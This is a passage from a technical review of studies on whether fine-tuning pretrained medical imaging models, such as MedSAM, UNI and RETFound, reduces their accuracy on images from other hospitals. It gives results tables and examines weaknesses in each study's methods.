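The lower two rows used random changes to stain, colour and sharpness during training. Full fine-tuning won at every hospital, with and without them. (The five scores in the first row actually average 90.6, and hospital 2 has the same score to two decimals in both linear-probing rows, so one figure is probably a copying error. The conclusion doesn't depend on it.)

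Linear probing did worst at hospital 5, whose images differ markedly in colour from those of most other hospitals. Fine-tuning beat it there by 15 points, or by 6 when the colours of the training images were altered. The frozen features evidently responded to the colour difference, so the head had to learn to ignore it. Altering the colours gave the head examples to learn from, while fine-tuning could also change the features themselves.

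Part of the gap may come from the training settings. The researchers used the same starting learning rate, 0.001, for all the pretrained models, and a head trained alone may need a higher one. External accuracy also fluctuated between epochs while internal accuracy rose almost smoothly, so the size of the gap may depend on when training stopped.

The internal scores were misleading, as in the optimiser experiments on these slides. With hospital 5 held out, KimiaNet with altered images had the lowest internal accuracy of the pretrained models and the highest external accuracy.

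### What decides whether fine-tuning helps

KimiaNet is an older and weaker encoder than UNI, which may be why fine-tuning helped it so much. The result can reverse when the features are already stable across sites. *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) started from anatomix, a biomedical imaging model with such features. Fine-tuning the whole model, or only its decoder (the part that turns features into an output image), on labels from the training sites did worse on every dataset than a method that kept the features frozen. That method was more elaborate than a linear head, so the experiment doesn't establish erosion in the strict sense, but it suggests that label training adds little robustness when the features are already robust.

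However, a low robustness index is not enough to predict that fine-tuning will help. UNI has one of the lower scores on lymph nodes. Enda and colleagues fine-tuned it on Hokkaido slides, which made it worse in Vienna. Lin and colleagues trained it with LoRA, which made it slightly better at new institutions. Both groups started from the same weights, but their tasks and methods differed, and so did their training data, which came from one pathology department in Enda's study and many institutions in Lin's.

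The variety of the training data matters because fine-tuning can only discard a cue that sometimes fails to predict the label during training. Sikaroudi and colleagues built an extreme example by printing the correct label, 0 or 1, in the corner of every training image. KimiaNet learned to rely on the digit, and its accuracy on images without digits was about 50%, no better than guessing. The same pretrained weights had reached 96% at that hospital after normal fine-tuning. A site signature that coincides with the diagnosis is a subtler cue of the same kind.

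Data from four hospitals with balanced labels can separate site from disease, because a feature that works only with one hospital's stain fails on patches from the other three. Single-site data usually can't, because the site signature is either constant or, as at Mount Sinai, varies with the diagnosis. A hospital can add some of the missing variation without new diagnoses by rescanning a few slides on another scanner or having another laboratory stain neighbouring sections. In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, adding a few slides with other stains helped.

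Another option is to start from an encoder that someone has already made more robust, such as the released version of Phikon-v2. Neither of the 2026 studies fine-tuned its improved encoders on one hospital's labels and then tested them at another. Single-site labels would not train the encoder to stay insensitive to stain and scanner, so full fine-tuning could undo some of the gain. Training only a linear head is the safer choice until someone runs that test.

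## Skin lesions: fine-tuning a segmentation model

Some segmentation models can outline a tumour or an organ without further training, so the frozen baseline doesn't need a new head. Researchers can compare the fine-tuned model directly with the original on external images.

Haralovic, Akkaraju and colleagues (2026), in *When Adaptation Hurts*, made this comparison with MedSAM, a segmentation model for medical images. They adapted it in six ways on one collection of skin images, then tested it on a second skin collection, on breast ultrasound and on mammograms. On the second skin collection, the average changes were small, and two methods helped. On ultrasound and mammograms, all six did worse on average than the unadapted model, some of them much worse.

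### MedSAM and its box prompts

In *Segment anything in medical images*, Ma, He and colleagues (2024) built MedSAM by fine-tuning SAM, the model pretrained on everyday photographs. They collected 1,570,263 medical images with expert outlines and trained on 80% of them. The images came from ten types of imaging, including dermoscopy (magnified photographs of the skin), ultrasound and mammography.

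MedSAM has three parts. The image encoder, with 89.7 million weights, turns the image into features. The user draws a box around the structure, and the prompt encoder turns the box's corners into numbers. The mask decoder, with 4.1 million weights, combines the outputs of both encoders to produce the outline, so it does the job of the head. The box is necessary because a user might want to outline either the liver or a liver tumour in the same CT image.

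The box also gives the model much of the answer. *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images* reports that, on the first of eight groups of pathology slides, MedSAM's Dice was 79% when the box surrounded the tumour and 48% when it surrounded all the tissue on the slide. Filling in the tumour box and scoring it as the segmentation gave a Dice of 74%. A high Dice may therefore be due more to the box than to the model's analysis of the image.

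Ma and colleagues also trained networks for single tasks, such as outlining polyps. These often did very well on images from their own source and much worse on images from elsewhere, while MedSAM still performed well without further training. Unadapted MedSAM is therefore a strong baseline at a new hospital.

### Six ways to adapt it

The training images came from ISIC 2018, a collection of 2,594 dermoscopic images that the International Skin Imaging Collaboration released for a competition. It is a single source, though probably a more varied one than a single hospital's archive. Haralovic and colleagues used 80% of the images for training and ran each method three times for five epochs. The prompt encoder stayed frozen throughout. The methods were:

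- Full fine-tuning, which updates the image encoder and the mask decoder.
- Decoder-only fine-tuning.
- LoRA with a rank of 8, in the encoder and the decoder.
- LoRA in the encoder only.
- Shallow visual prompt tuning, which freezes the encoder but adds ten trainable vectors to its input, next to the vectors that represent the image. The decoder also trains.
- Deep visual prompt tuning, which adds ten such vectors at each of the encoder's 12 blocks.

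The researchers simulated the imprecise boxes that real users draw by computing exact boxes from the expert outlines and enlarging them. They trained each method with exact boxes, boxes enlarged by 20 pixels, and boxes randomly enlarged by up to 100 pixels. They tested every model with boxes whose sides were longer by 0, 20, 50, 100 and 200 pixels on average, in images 1,024 pixels wide.

The table shows the change in Dice from unadapted MedSAM, averaged over all the training and test boxes. PH2 is the second skin collection, with 200 images. The last column combines 647 ultrasound images and 362 mammograms.

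| Method | ISIC 2018 | PH2 | Ultrasound and mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | +0.007 | +0.008 | −0.018 |
| LoRA | +0.021 | +0.026 | −0.176 |
| Encoder-only LoRA | −0.001 | −0.005 | −0.043 |
| Decoder only | −0.003 | −0.005 | −0.052 |
| Shallow visual prompt tuning | 0.000 | −0.001 | −0.172 |
| Deep visual prompt tuning | −0.001 | −0.002 | −0.154 |

### A second skin collection

PH2 is the closest this experiment comes to testing on another hospital's data, because its lesions and images are of the same kind but come from a different source. LoRA and full fine-tuning both improved on unadapted MedSAM on PH2, and the gains varied little between runs (standard deviations of 0.001 and 0.002). The largest loss was half a point of Dice.

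Even that loss may not be real for encoder-only LoRA, because averaging the scores in the study's appendix gives a change on PH2 of about +0.007, not the published −0.005. The same calculation reproduces the published figures for LoRA and full fine-tuning.

PH2 is also a very mild test. With exact boxes, unadapted MedSAM scored 0.907 on ISIC 2018 and 0.905 on PH2. After full fine-tuning on exact boxes, it scored 0.961 and 0.958. The shift from ISIC 2018 to PH2 resembles the one from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, so PH2 can't show what would happen at a hospital whose images look noticeably different.

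The boxes have a larger effect than the averages show. These are the Dice scores on PH2 for unadapted MedSAM and two fully fine-tuned versions.

| Average enlargement of the test box (pixels) | 0 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 0.905 | 0.915 | 0.911 | 0.876 | 0.799 |
| Fine-tuned on exact boxes | 0.958 | 0.939 | 0.898 | 0.832 | 0.743 |
| Fine-tuned on random boxes | 0.945 | 0.940 | 0.929 | 0.902 | 0.863 |

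Fine-tuning on exact boxes raised the score by five points over the unadapted model when the test boxes were exact, but lowered it by four to six points when they were 100 or 200 pixels too large. This fine-tuning made the model less robust on skin images because the model learned to rely on the edges of the box, which works only where people draw tight boxes. Training on random boxes scored about one point lower than training on exact boxes when the test boxes were exact, but it beat the unadapted model at every box size.

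This could easily happen in a hospital, where one or two people may draw all the training boxes in the same style. Varying the boxes during training takes little effort and needs no extra labels, like varying the colours of pathology slides. Enlarging a PH2 box by 100 pixels increases its area by 35% on average, which seems like an error a hurried user could make. However, nobody in this study drew boxes by hand, so it isn't clear how much real boxes differ between hospitals.

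### Forgetting on ultrasound and mammograms

The large losses in the last column of the table of averages are weak evidence about transfer between hospitals. Segmenting a breast ultrasound is a different task from segmenting a photograph of a mole, and a dermatology department has no reason to run its adapted model on mammograms. The losses are a case of forgetting, because MedSAM's original training covered ultrasound and mammography and the adapted models lost an ability that the original had.

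Forgetting matters if a hospital wants to use one model in several departments. The simplest solution is to keep the original weights and use the adapted version only for skin lesions. LoRA makes this convenient because it leaves the pretrained weights unchanged and adds separate matrices that the hospital can switch off.

*Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of SAM3 for Prompt-Driven Surgical Concept Segmentation* (2026) describes a similar loss after much broader training. SAM3 is a later model in the SAM series, and Medical SAM3 is a version that other developers fully fine-tuned on 33 medical datasets. On surgical images, Medical SAM3 did worse than the original SAM3. The researchers attribute this to full fine-tuning, which may have damaged the pretrained features. They got better results by adapting SAM3 with LoRA, but they trained that version on surgical images. The results therefore show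 that LoRA can learn the task, but not whether it forgets less than full fine-tuning.

Some of the average loss in the MedSAM experiment comes from the enlarged boxes. Mammogram lesions are small, so enlarging their boxes by 100 pixels increases the box area by 485%. At 200 pixels, even unadapted MedSAM had a Dice score of only 0.19 on mammograms. With exact boxes in both training and testing, the six methods separate into two groups.

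| Method | PH2 | Ultrasound |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 0.905 | 0.823 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.958 | 0.901 |
| Encoder-only LoRA | 0.960 | 0.908 |
| Decoder only | 0.947 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | 0.957 | 0.780 |
| Shallow visual prompt tuning | 0.943 | 0.792 |
| Deep visual prompt tuning | 0.946 | 0.802 |

All six methods scored within two points of one another on PH2. On ultrasound, three beat the unadapted model by seven to nine points and three fell below it. On mammograms, unadapted MedSAM had a Dice score of 0.69, compared with 0.83 after full fine-tuning and 0.51 after LoRA.

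Oddly, fine-tuning on skin lesions improved the outlines of breast tumours by 14 points. The most likely reason is again the box. Ma and colleagues trained MedSAM on boxes perturbed by up to 20 pixels, and on all four test sets the unadapted model did better with boxes 20 pixels too large than with exact ones. Fine-tuning on exact boxes taught it that the lesion reaches the edges of the box, which is also true of breast tumours. The gain is therefore probably weak evidence of how well the model interprets mammograms.

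LoRA failed in a different way. Haralovic and colleagues measured the 95th-percentile distance between the model's outline and the expert's, which is close to the largest error along the boundary. On mammograms with exact boxes, the median was 12 pixels for the unadapted model, 4 after full fine-tuning and 47 after LoRA. In the worst quarter of the images, LoRA's error was at least 438 pixels, over 40% of the image's width. An error that large around a small lesion suggests the model sometimes marked tissue far outside the box.

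Decoder-only fine-tuning and shallow visual prompt tuning give the cleanest comparison in the experiment. Both train the decoder and freeze the encoder's weights, and they differ only in the ten vectors that prompt tuning adds. Decoder-only fine-tuning lost 0.052 on ultrasound and mammograms, while shallow prompt tuning lost 0.172. Adding ten vectors tuned on skin images more than tripled the loss, so training few weights evidently doesn't protect against forgetting.

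The comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning is less controlled because their training settings differed. Full fine-tuning used a learning rate of 0.00001 and one image per step, while the parameter-efficient methods, including LoRA, used 0.0001 and four images per step. Haralovic and colleagues do not report a search for better settings, so some of LoRA's forgetting may come from its ten times higher learning rate.

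It is also unclear which weights "LoRA" covers here. The reported number of trainable weights is 4.4 million. Rank-8 corrections to two matrices in each of the 12 encoder blocks would need about 0.3 million, and MedSAM's whole decoder has 4.1 million, so the LoRA version seems to have retrained the entire decoder, although the description mentions only added matrices. The reported number for encoder-only LoRA is 4.1 million, which matches the decoder and is far too many for rank-8 matrices in the encoder alone. Either that number or the description is wrong, and if the decoder was not frozen, the case for encoder-only LoRA is harder to interpret.

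### Which part of the model drifted

To find out where the forgetting happened, Haralovic and colleagues compared each adapted model's features with the original's, layer by layer, using centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA measures how similarly two models arrange the same images. It is 1 if the arrangements are identical apart from rotation and overall scale, and 0 if they are unrelated.

With a single feature, CKA is the squared correlation between the two models' values. Suppose the original model gives three images the values −1, 0 and 1, and the adapted model gives them −1, −1 and 2. The products of the paired values sum to 3, and the squares sum to 2 for the original model and 6 for the adapted one, so CKA is 3² / (2 × 6) = 0.75. If the adapted model had given −2, 0 and 2, CKA would be 1, because doubling every value preserves the relative spacing of the images.

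They then correlated CKA with the change in Dice. On ultrasound and mammograms, models whose decoder features stayed closer to the original's lost less Dice, with rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.76 across parts of the decoder but only 0.09 for the encoder. On the two skin collections, the decoder's correlations were weak and the encoder's was slightly negative (−0.28), so models whose encoders changed more tended to gain slightly more. They conclude that forgetting comes from drift in the decoder, and they recommend encoder-only LoRA as the best parameter-efficient method.

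They also point out the main weakness of this analysis, which is that the 3,000 observations are not independent because they share images and pretrained weights. The p-values are therefore only descriptive. With six methods, much of the correlation may reflect differences between a few recipes.

The decoder explanation has other problems. The decoder's features depend on what the encoder passes to it, so they can drift even if no decoder weight changes. Full fine-tuning updated every decoder weight, yet caused the least forgetting. The appendix also describes LoRA and full fine-tuning as better preserving the decoder's structure, and presents this as consistent with their robustness, but LoRA had the largest loss. A useful test would be to put the original decoder back into an adapted model and see whether performance on mammograms recovers.

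The CKA scores fit the distortion theory in one respect, because full fine-tuning changed the features of familiar images most. With exact boxes, its average CKA was 0.78 on ISIC 2018, 0.83 on PH2, 0.95 on mammograms and 0.96 on ultrasound. LoRA showed the same pattern but changed the features more on every dataset, with a CKA of 0.57 on ISIC 2018 and 0.76 on mammograms, although it trained less than a twentieth as many weights. Both kinds of prompt tuning changed the features of unfamiliar images more than those of familiar ones, which fits their large performance losses on unfamiliar images.

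### A 3D model with stable features

The anatomix result, in which fine-tuning performed worse than a method with frozen features, also comes from segmentation, but little of it involves a change of hospital. The model takes whole CT or MRI volumes and computes features for each voxel (a 3D pixel). Its developers trained it only on synthetic volumes so that the features would stay the same across scanners and imaging techniques.

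MaskGen, the frozen-feature method in *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization*, feeds the features and the raw image into a new segmentation network. These are the average Dice scores (%) on external test images, with an ordinary network trained from random weights for reference.

| Change between training and test images | From scratch | Whole model fine-tuned | Decoder fine-tuned | MaskGen |
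|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate MRI, new sites | 83.0 | 84.2 | 83.8 | 84.7 |
| Heart MRI, more severe disease | 63.6 | 64.6 | 63.2 | 65.8 |
| Brain tumour MRI, new type of sequence | 38.9 | 37.7 | 39.5 | 46.2 |
| Abdominal MRI, new contrast phase and sites | 25.3 | 23.7 | 27.7 | 46.0 |
| Abdominal organs, CT to MRI | 57.4 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 67.5 |
| Brain vessels, CT to MRI | 24.6 | 17.3 | 18.5 | 47.8 |

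MaskGen scored highest in every row, but only the prostate row tests a change of hospital alone. There, MaskGen beat full fine-tuning by half a point, about the standard error of each score. The big gaps appear when the imaging technique changes, a much larger shift than most hospitals would ask a model to handle.

Full fine-tuning also barely improved on training from scratch, and for brain vessels it was seven points worse. The pretrained model's stability seems to have mostly disappeared. The training recipe may explain this. The researchers report one starting learning rate (0.0002) for all methods and runs of 250,000 steps, which is a lot of training for a network of 5.9 million weights that already has useful features. They did not report trying LP-FT or a lower rate.

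MaskGen also has advantages that a simple frozen baseline would lack. It receives the raw image as well as the features, and its new network has 36.9 million weights, six times as many as anatomix. The researchers also trained networks on the frozen features alone, but they published only validation scores for them, which aren't comparable with the test scores in the table.

Still, freezing an encoder does not ensure that a model relies on its features. On the prostate images, a network that received both the raw image and the features had a validation score of 84.5. The researchers found that such networks relied heavily on the raw image, which was easier to use on the training data. MaskGen therefore hides randomly chosen inputs during training, so that the network must sometimes work without the raw image. Hiding half the inputs raised the score to 87.2.

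The frozen features helped most when labels were scarce. With only five labelled patients from the training sites, MaskGen scored 64.2 on prostate images from new sites, compared with 27.8 for the network trained from scratch. The experiment did not include a fine-tuned anatomix, which is the comparison a small hospital would need.

### Artificially damaged images

Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MedFM-Robust*, fine-tuned MedSAM and SAM-Med2D, another medical version of SAM, on five segmentation tasks: skin lesions, brain tumours, endoscopy images, and the optic disc and optic cup at the back of the eye. To measure robustness, they then added noise, blur, rotation and other defects to the test images at five levels of severity. Some of the defects were specific to one kind of imaging.

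They measured IoU, the overlap between two outlines divided by the total area they cover. Like Dice, it runs from 0 to 1, but it is lower for imperfect outlines, so a Dice of 0.90 corresponds to an IoU of 0.82. Damage lowered IoU by an average of 0.025 after full fine-tuning and 0.048 after LoRA, hence the claim that LoRA degrades nearly twice as much.

Cui and colleagues compared the two methods on the same pretrained models, so different starting points don't explain the difference in results. But the difference depends heavily on which model they adapted. The table shows the average drop in IoU from the general kinds of damage, such as noise and blur.

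| Method | MedSAM | SAM-Med2D |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.021 | 0.019 |
| Decoder only | 0.022 | 0.032 |
| LoRA | 0.025 | 0.051 |

With SAM-Med2D, LoRA's drop was more than two and a half times that of full fine-tuning. With MedSAM, LoRA's drop was smaller than full fine-tuning's on skin lesions, brain tumours and endoscopy images, but its average drop was a fifth larger because of the optic disc and cup.

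Comparing only the drops in score makes LoRA look better than it was on those three tasks. On skin lesions, MedSAM with LoRA fell by 0.015 from an IoU of 0.926, while the fully fine-tuned version fell by 0.020 from 0.953 and so still scored higher on the damaged images. On the optic cup, LoRA started far behind (0.761 against 0.907). It had evidently not learned that task well, possibly because of its settings. All the segmentation methods used a learning rate of 0.0001, and the paper doesn't give the LoRA rank for segmentation, although the rank can determine whether LoRA or full fine-tuning performs better.

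The two MedSAM studies have conflicting results on skin lesions. On average, LoRA did better than full fine-tuning in the first study and worse in the second. The first study used a learning rate ten times higher for LoRA than for full fine-tuning, while the second used the same rate for both. Neither study searched for the best rate for each method, so neither ranking is reliable.

Cui and colleagues also report large performance drops for MedGemma, a medical model that handles images and text. After LoRA training to draw a box around a structure the user names, its success rate fell from 65.4% on clean images to 22.3% on damaged ones. They did not fully fine-tune MedGemma for this task, so the drop can't be attributed to LoRA.

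These results don't measure whether fine-tuning eroded robustness, for two reasons. The segmentation comparison doesn't include unadapted MedSAM or SAM-Med2D, so any of the fine-tuned versions could be more or less robust than the original. The damaged images also come from the same collections as the training images. Added blur or noise may imitate a worse scanner, but it doesn't change the patients, the annotators' habits, or the mix of diseases.

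## Chest radiographs and retinal photographs

Models for chest radiographs and retinal photographs are easy to test on data from other hospitals, because public collections of both exist from several countries. Two studies each used such collections to adapt the same encoder to a single source, once frozen and once fine-tuned, and tested both versions on other sources. Fine-tuning barely changed external performance on chest radiographs, while its effect on retinal photographs depended on the encoder. Most other comparisons of adaptation methods on these images used only internal test data.

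### Trained in Boston, tested at Stanford and in Vietnam

*BenchMD* (Wantlin, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses external tests. For chest radiographs, the researchers trained models on MIMIC-CXR, from a medical centre in Boston, and tested them on CheXpert, from Stanford, and VinDr-CXR, from two hospitals in Vietnam. The models had to detect five findings, such as an enlarged heart. For retinal photographs, they had to grade diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina, from 0 (none) to 4. The training photographs came from Messidor-2, a French collection, and the test photographs from an Indian eye-care system (APTOS 2019) and a Japanese university (Jinchi).

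The encoder closest to what this report means by a pretrained model is a small vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. It has 9.7 million weights, about a thirtieth as many as UNI. Both methods used all the training labels, and their AUROCs are below.

| Test images | Frozen encoder, trained linear head | Full fine-tuning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest: MIMIC-CXR (internal) | 0.669 | 0.792 | +0.123 |
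| Chest: CheXpert | 0.812 | 0.813 | +0.001 |
| Chest: VinDr-CXR | 0.628 | 0.628 | 0.000 |
| Retina: Messidor-2 (internal) | 0.741 | 1.000 | +0.259 |
| Retina: APTOS 2019 | 0.641 | 0.673 | +0.032 |
| Retina: Jinchi | 0.587 | 0.602 | +0.015 |

The chest results match case B of the invented table. Fine-tuning raised AUROC by 12 points in Boston and added nothing at the other hospitals. The frozen model scored higher at Stanford than in Boston, so the Stanford images were evidently easier for it.

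*BenchMD* also covers skin lesions and mammograms. On its seven external image collections, the ImageNet encoder never did worse after full fine-tuning, and its largest gain was 0.032. Wantlin and colleagues also pretrained three encoders by self-supervision on the Boston radiographs. Fine-tuning raised the external AUROC of all three, by up to 0.016 at Stanford and 0.074 in Vietnam.

There are several reasons to treat these results with caution. The perfect internal score for grading retinopathy isn't credible, and the most likely cause is that some photographs appeared in both the training and validation sets. If so, the overlap also worsened the fine-tuned results on the external photographs, because the researchers kept the epoch with the best validation score and would have selected an overfitted model. The chest scores may contain copying errors, since 0.576 appears six times among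 the 25 published scores for VinDr-CXR. The frozen features were also weak, with external AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.64 on three of the four collections in the table, so fine-tuning had little room to make performance worse.

One result does suggest harm from more local training. The ImageNet encoder fine-tuned on at most 256 photographs per retinopathy grade scored 0.890 internally, on Messidor-2, and 0.679 on the Japanese photographs. With all the labels, the internal score rose to 1.000 and the Japanese score fell to 0.602. The Indian score barely changed (0.683 and 0.673). These scores have no confidence intervals, so the fall in the Japanese score may be noise.

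### "Cross-dataset" tests with a new head

Bundele, Sarıtaş and colleagues (2025) also report cross-dataset results in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning in Medical Imaging*. They pretrained an encoder on one of 11 small medical datasets, froze it, and trained a new linear head on each of the other datasets. Because the head learned from labelled images from the same source as the test images, these tests are not external in the sense used here. They also included no fine-tuned model, so they can't show whether fine-tuning erodes robustness.

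Frozen encoders pretrained on colon pathology lost between 3% and 10% of the accuracy that an encoder pretrained on the target dataset reached, depending on the self-supervision method. Those pretrained on retinal photographs lost between 14% and 32%. Starting the pretraining from ImageNet weights improved accuracy on all 11 datasets. An encoder pretrained on only one narrow collection is therefore a poor substitute for a broadly pretrained one, even when its new head is trained on the target images. The comparison omits the large chest collection in the set because its images can have several labels at once, so the only chest data are pneumonia images.

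### Six Italian hospitals

*Benchmarking Foundation Models and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Prognosis Prediction in Medical Imaging* (2025) compares ways of adapting 11 pretrained models to predict the outcome of COVID-19 from a chest radiograph. Four of the six tasks have internal tests, and the other two have external tests. The external tasks use 1,585 patients from six Italian hospitals. The researchers trained on five hospitals and tested on the sixth, holding out each in turn. Their training data for these tasks are therefore more varied than single-site data.

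The main measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which accounts for unequal class sizes and is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing. The table shows the coefficient multiplied by 100 for seven of the models on one task, separating mild from severe disease. The ± values are standard deviations across the held-out hospitals.

| Model | Weights (millions) | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning |
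|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, small | 21 | 34.2 ± 10.6 | 49.6 ± 13.8 |
| DINOv2, base | 86 | 35.0 ± 5.9 | 35.9 ± 11.3 |
| DINOv2, large | 300 | 35.0 ± 5.9 | 18.5 ± 8.2 |
| CLIP, large | 300 | 33.5 ± 9.0 | 17.5 ± 13.2 |
| PubMedCLIP | 86 | 34.6 ± 6.6 | 47.4 ± 13.7 |
| MedCLIP, convolutional | 23 | 33.7 ± 8.8 | 39.4 ± 8.7 |
| MedCLIP, transformer | 27 | 27.3 ± 16.4 | 18.3 ± 9.2 |

The 11 models averaged 33.0 with linear probing and 33.9 with full fine-tuning, because large gains and losses largely cancelled out. Fine-tuning raised the scores of seven models and lowered those of four, and the two largest models lost about half their score. The two versions of MedCLIP were trained on the same chest radiographs and reports, yet fine-tuning raised the score of one and lowered that of the other.

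The training recipe is a likely cause. The researchers used SGD with a starting learning rate of 0.001 for every model and method. SGD also did badly with several transformers on the lymph-node patches, and a learning rate that suits a small convolutional network can be far too high for a transformer with 300 million weights. The result is fair evidence that careless full fine-tuning can reduce a large model's performance at a new hospital, but it only weakly supports the idea that large models are unsuited to full fine-tuning.

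For the large DINOv2, five of the ten published scores on this task, including the one for linear probing, are identical to the base version's down to the standard deviation. They were probably copied, so the large model's true linear-probing baseline is unknown. Its LoRA scores of 36.6 at rank 4 and 31.8 at rank 8 are not copies, so full fine-tuning did do much worse than a lighter update.

The second task was predicting death, and only 16% of patients belonged to the smaller class. Four fully fine-tuned transformers have the same score (12.8 ± 3.8), which suggests that they made the same prediction for nearly every patient. Fine-tuning again improved the scores of the small DINOv2, from 15.3 to 28.2, and PubMedCLIP, from 8.2 to 44.9.

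### Chest comparisons within one source

Lian, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Less Could Be Better*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on radiographs from the NIH, CheXpert and RSNA collections. They used two encoders pretrained on MIMIC-CXR by self-supervision and tuned them on 1%, 10% and 100% of the labels. The tests are internal, because each model's test images came from the collection it was tuned on. The study also has no comparison with a frozen encoder.

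LoRA scored higher in 13 of the 18 comparisons. Its largest gain was 2.9 points of AUROC (77.1 against 74.2), with 1% of the NIH labels. Averaged over both encoders and all three collections, its lead was 0.8 points with 1% of the labels and 0.6 with 10%, and it disappeared with all the labels. A hospital with few labels has some reason to prefer LoRA for its own patients, but the study doesn't show how the model would perform at another hospital.

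In a side experiment relevant to forgetting, the researchers doubled the pretraining length and then tuned on 1% of the NIH labels. The longer pretraining improved the LoRA version by 1.2 points and made the fully fine-tuned one slightly worse. The researchers suggest that LoRA keeps more of what the encoder learned in pretraining because it trains few weights. That is plausible, but the experiment covers only one encoder and one dataset.

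*Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (Li, Dapamede and colleagues, 2025) also makes an internal comparison. It evaluates eight encoders on two tasks, detecting an enlarged heart and detecting a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), using linear probing and full fine-tuning at a very low encoder learning rate of 0.0000001. On the heart task, general-purpose encoders gained most from fine-tuning; SigLIP2, for example, rose from 0.866 to 0.919. MedImageInsights, a medical encoder that had the best frozen score, fell from 0.945 to 0.937.

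The published p-value for that fall is 0.025. A Friedman test on two methods and five folds gives this value when all five folds move in the same direction, so the loss was consistent, though small. The loss was on internal data, where the distortion theory doesn't predict one.

Li and colleagues also found that models with frozen encoders relied on a shortcut, the chest tubes that doctors often use to drain a pneumothorax. A tube was visible in 77% of the radiographs with a small pneumothorax but only 11% of those without one. With frozen encoders, MedImageInsights detected 97% of the small pneumothoraces when a tube was present, but none of the encoders did better than guessing when there was no tube. After fine-tuning, MedImageInsights detected 72% of the small pneumothoraces without a tube, and Ark+, another medical encoder, detected 59%.

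Freezing the encoder therefore gave no protection against this shortcut, while fine-tuning helped somewhat. A model that relies on tubes would do badly in an emergency department that takes the radiograph before treatment, even in the same hospital.

### Trained on one camera in India

Nouyed, Al-Mamun and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest external test on retinal photographs, in *Comparative Analysis of General-Purpose vs. Domain-Specific Multimodal Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*. They trained models to separate eyes with diabetic retinopathy from normal ones using IDRiD, a set of 516 Indian photographs taken with one model of camera. They then tested on 1,600 photographs from another collection, DeepDRiD.

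The researchers adapted four encoders. RETFound was pretrained on retinal images alone, EyeCLIP on eye images paired with text, MedSigLIP on many kinds of medical image and text, and a ViT-L on ImageNet. Fine-tuning here means updating the head and the last two transformer blocks. Full fine-tuning brought no substantial improvement. The table shows AUROC in per cent, with the internal scores from ten-fold cross-validation on IDRiD.

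| Encoder | Internal, probed | Internal, fine-tuned | External, probed | External, fine-tuned | External difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedSigLIP | 97.9 | 98.1 | 91.2 | 88.2 | −3.0 |
| RETFound | 93.3 | 86.9 | 79.9 | 59.5 | −20.4 |
| EyeCLIP | 95.6 | 94.4 | 77.1 | 82.2 | +5.1 |
| ViT-L (ImageNet) | 92.5 | 94.2 | 57.3 | 72.4 | +15.1 |

Fine-tuning lowered the external performance of two encoders and improved that of the other two. The two that got worse had the highest scores on DeepDRiD when frozen. This fits Kumar and colleagues' finding on animal photographs, where fine-tuning hurt a good encoder and helped a weaker one, but four encoders are too few to establish a trend.

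MedSigLIP's loss is the more informative of the two because its internal accuracy barely moved (94.4% with a linear head and 94.8% after fine-tuning). A hospital checking only its own images would have seen no reason to prefer either version, but on the external photographs the fine-tuned version lost three points of AUROC and 3.5 points of accuracy. UNI showed the same pattern on the Vienna slides. With 1,600 test images, an AUROC near 90% has a standard error of a little under one point, so the choice of test images probably doesn't explain the loss. Variation between training runs might explain it, since the external scores come from one run per model.

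RETFound's drop in performance looks more like failed training. Its internal accuracy fell from 86.8% to 77.1%, which a hospital would notice before using the model. On DeepDRiD, the fine-tuned version flagged 98.4% of diseased eyes but correctly classified only 0.8% of normal ones, so it labelled almost everything as diseased.

Accuracy overstates how much fine-tuning improved EyeCLIP. Fine-tuning raised its external accuracy from 55.4% to 72.8%, but its AUROC by only 5.1 points. The frozen version's cut-off suited the Indian photographs but not the external ones, so it detected only 21% of the diseased eyes. A new cut-off would have closed much of the accuracy gap without changing the encoder.

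The fine-tuned models were trained on images with random changes in colour, blur and rotation, but no such changes are described for the linear probes. This may account for part of the gains for EyeCLIP and the ViT-L. It makes MedSigLIP's result more striking, because its fine-tuned version did worse than its linear probe despite that advantage.

Nouyed and colleagues also tested a model with no local training. MedGemma, a chat model that uses MedSigLIP as its image encoder, answered a written question about each photograph in a sample of 516 from DeepDRiD. Its sensitivity and specificity averaged 81.6%. On the full collection, the same average for MedSigLIP was 80.0% after fine-tuning and 83.9% with a linear head. Training only a head on the 516 Indian labels therefore added about two points over using no labels, and fine-tuning the encoder as well added nothing.

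### Why the internal retinal results conflict

The fall in RETFound's internal accuracy seems to contradict *Benchmarking Vision Encoders for Image Classification in Ophthalmology* (Zoellin, Merk and György, 2026), which tested 34 encoders, including several versions of RETFound, on 39 tasks. Average accuracy was higher after full fine-tuning than with linear probing for every encoder. The tests were internal, with 70% of each dataset used for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing.

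The two findings are compatible. Zoellin and colleagues' claim is about an average over 39 tasks, many with far more images than IDRiD, so fine-tuning can still do worse on a small dataset. They also searched for each encoder's learning rate on one retinopathy task and reused it on the others, whereas Nouyed and colleagues report a fixed recipe for each encoder. RETFound's 9.7-point loss therefore probably reflects its recipe and the small dataset more than a general weakness of fine-tuning.

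The advantage also varied in size. It was only 0.91 points for the largest DINOv2 model, and neither an encoder's size nor the kind of images it was trained on predicted how much it would gain. Such a small internal gain is a weak reason to update more than a billion weights, especially since the same model ranked much lower among the encoders when the learning rate was badly chosen.

The ranking of encoders also changed with the training method. Virchow, which was pretrained only on pathology slides, ranked first with full fine-tuning and twelfth with linear probing. Across all 34 encoders, the rank correlation between the two methods was about 0.6. A hospital that uses quick linear probes to pick an encoder before fine-tuning it may therefore miss the one that would have performed best.

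### A fine-tuned RETFound against a frozen RETFound-Green

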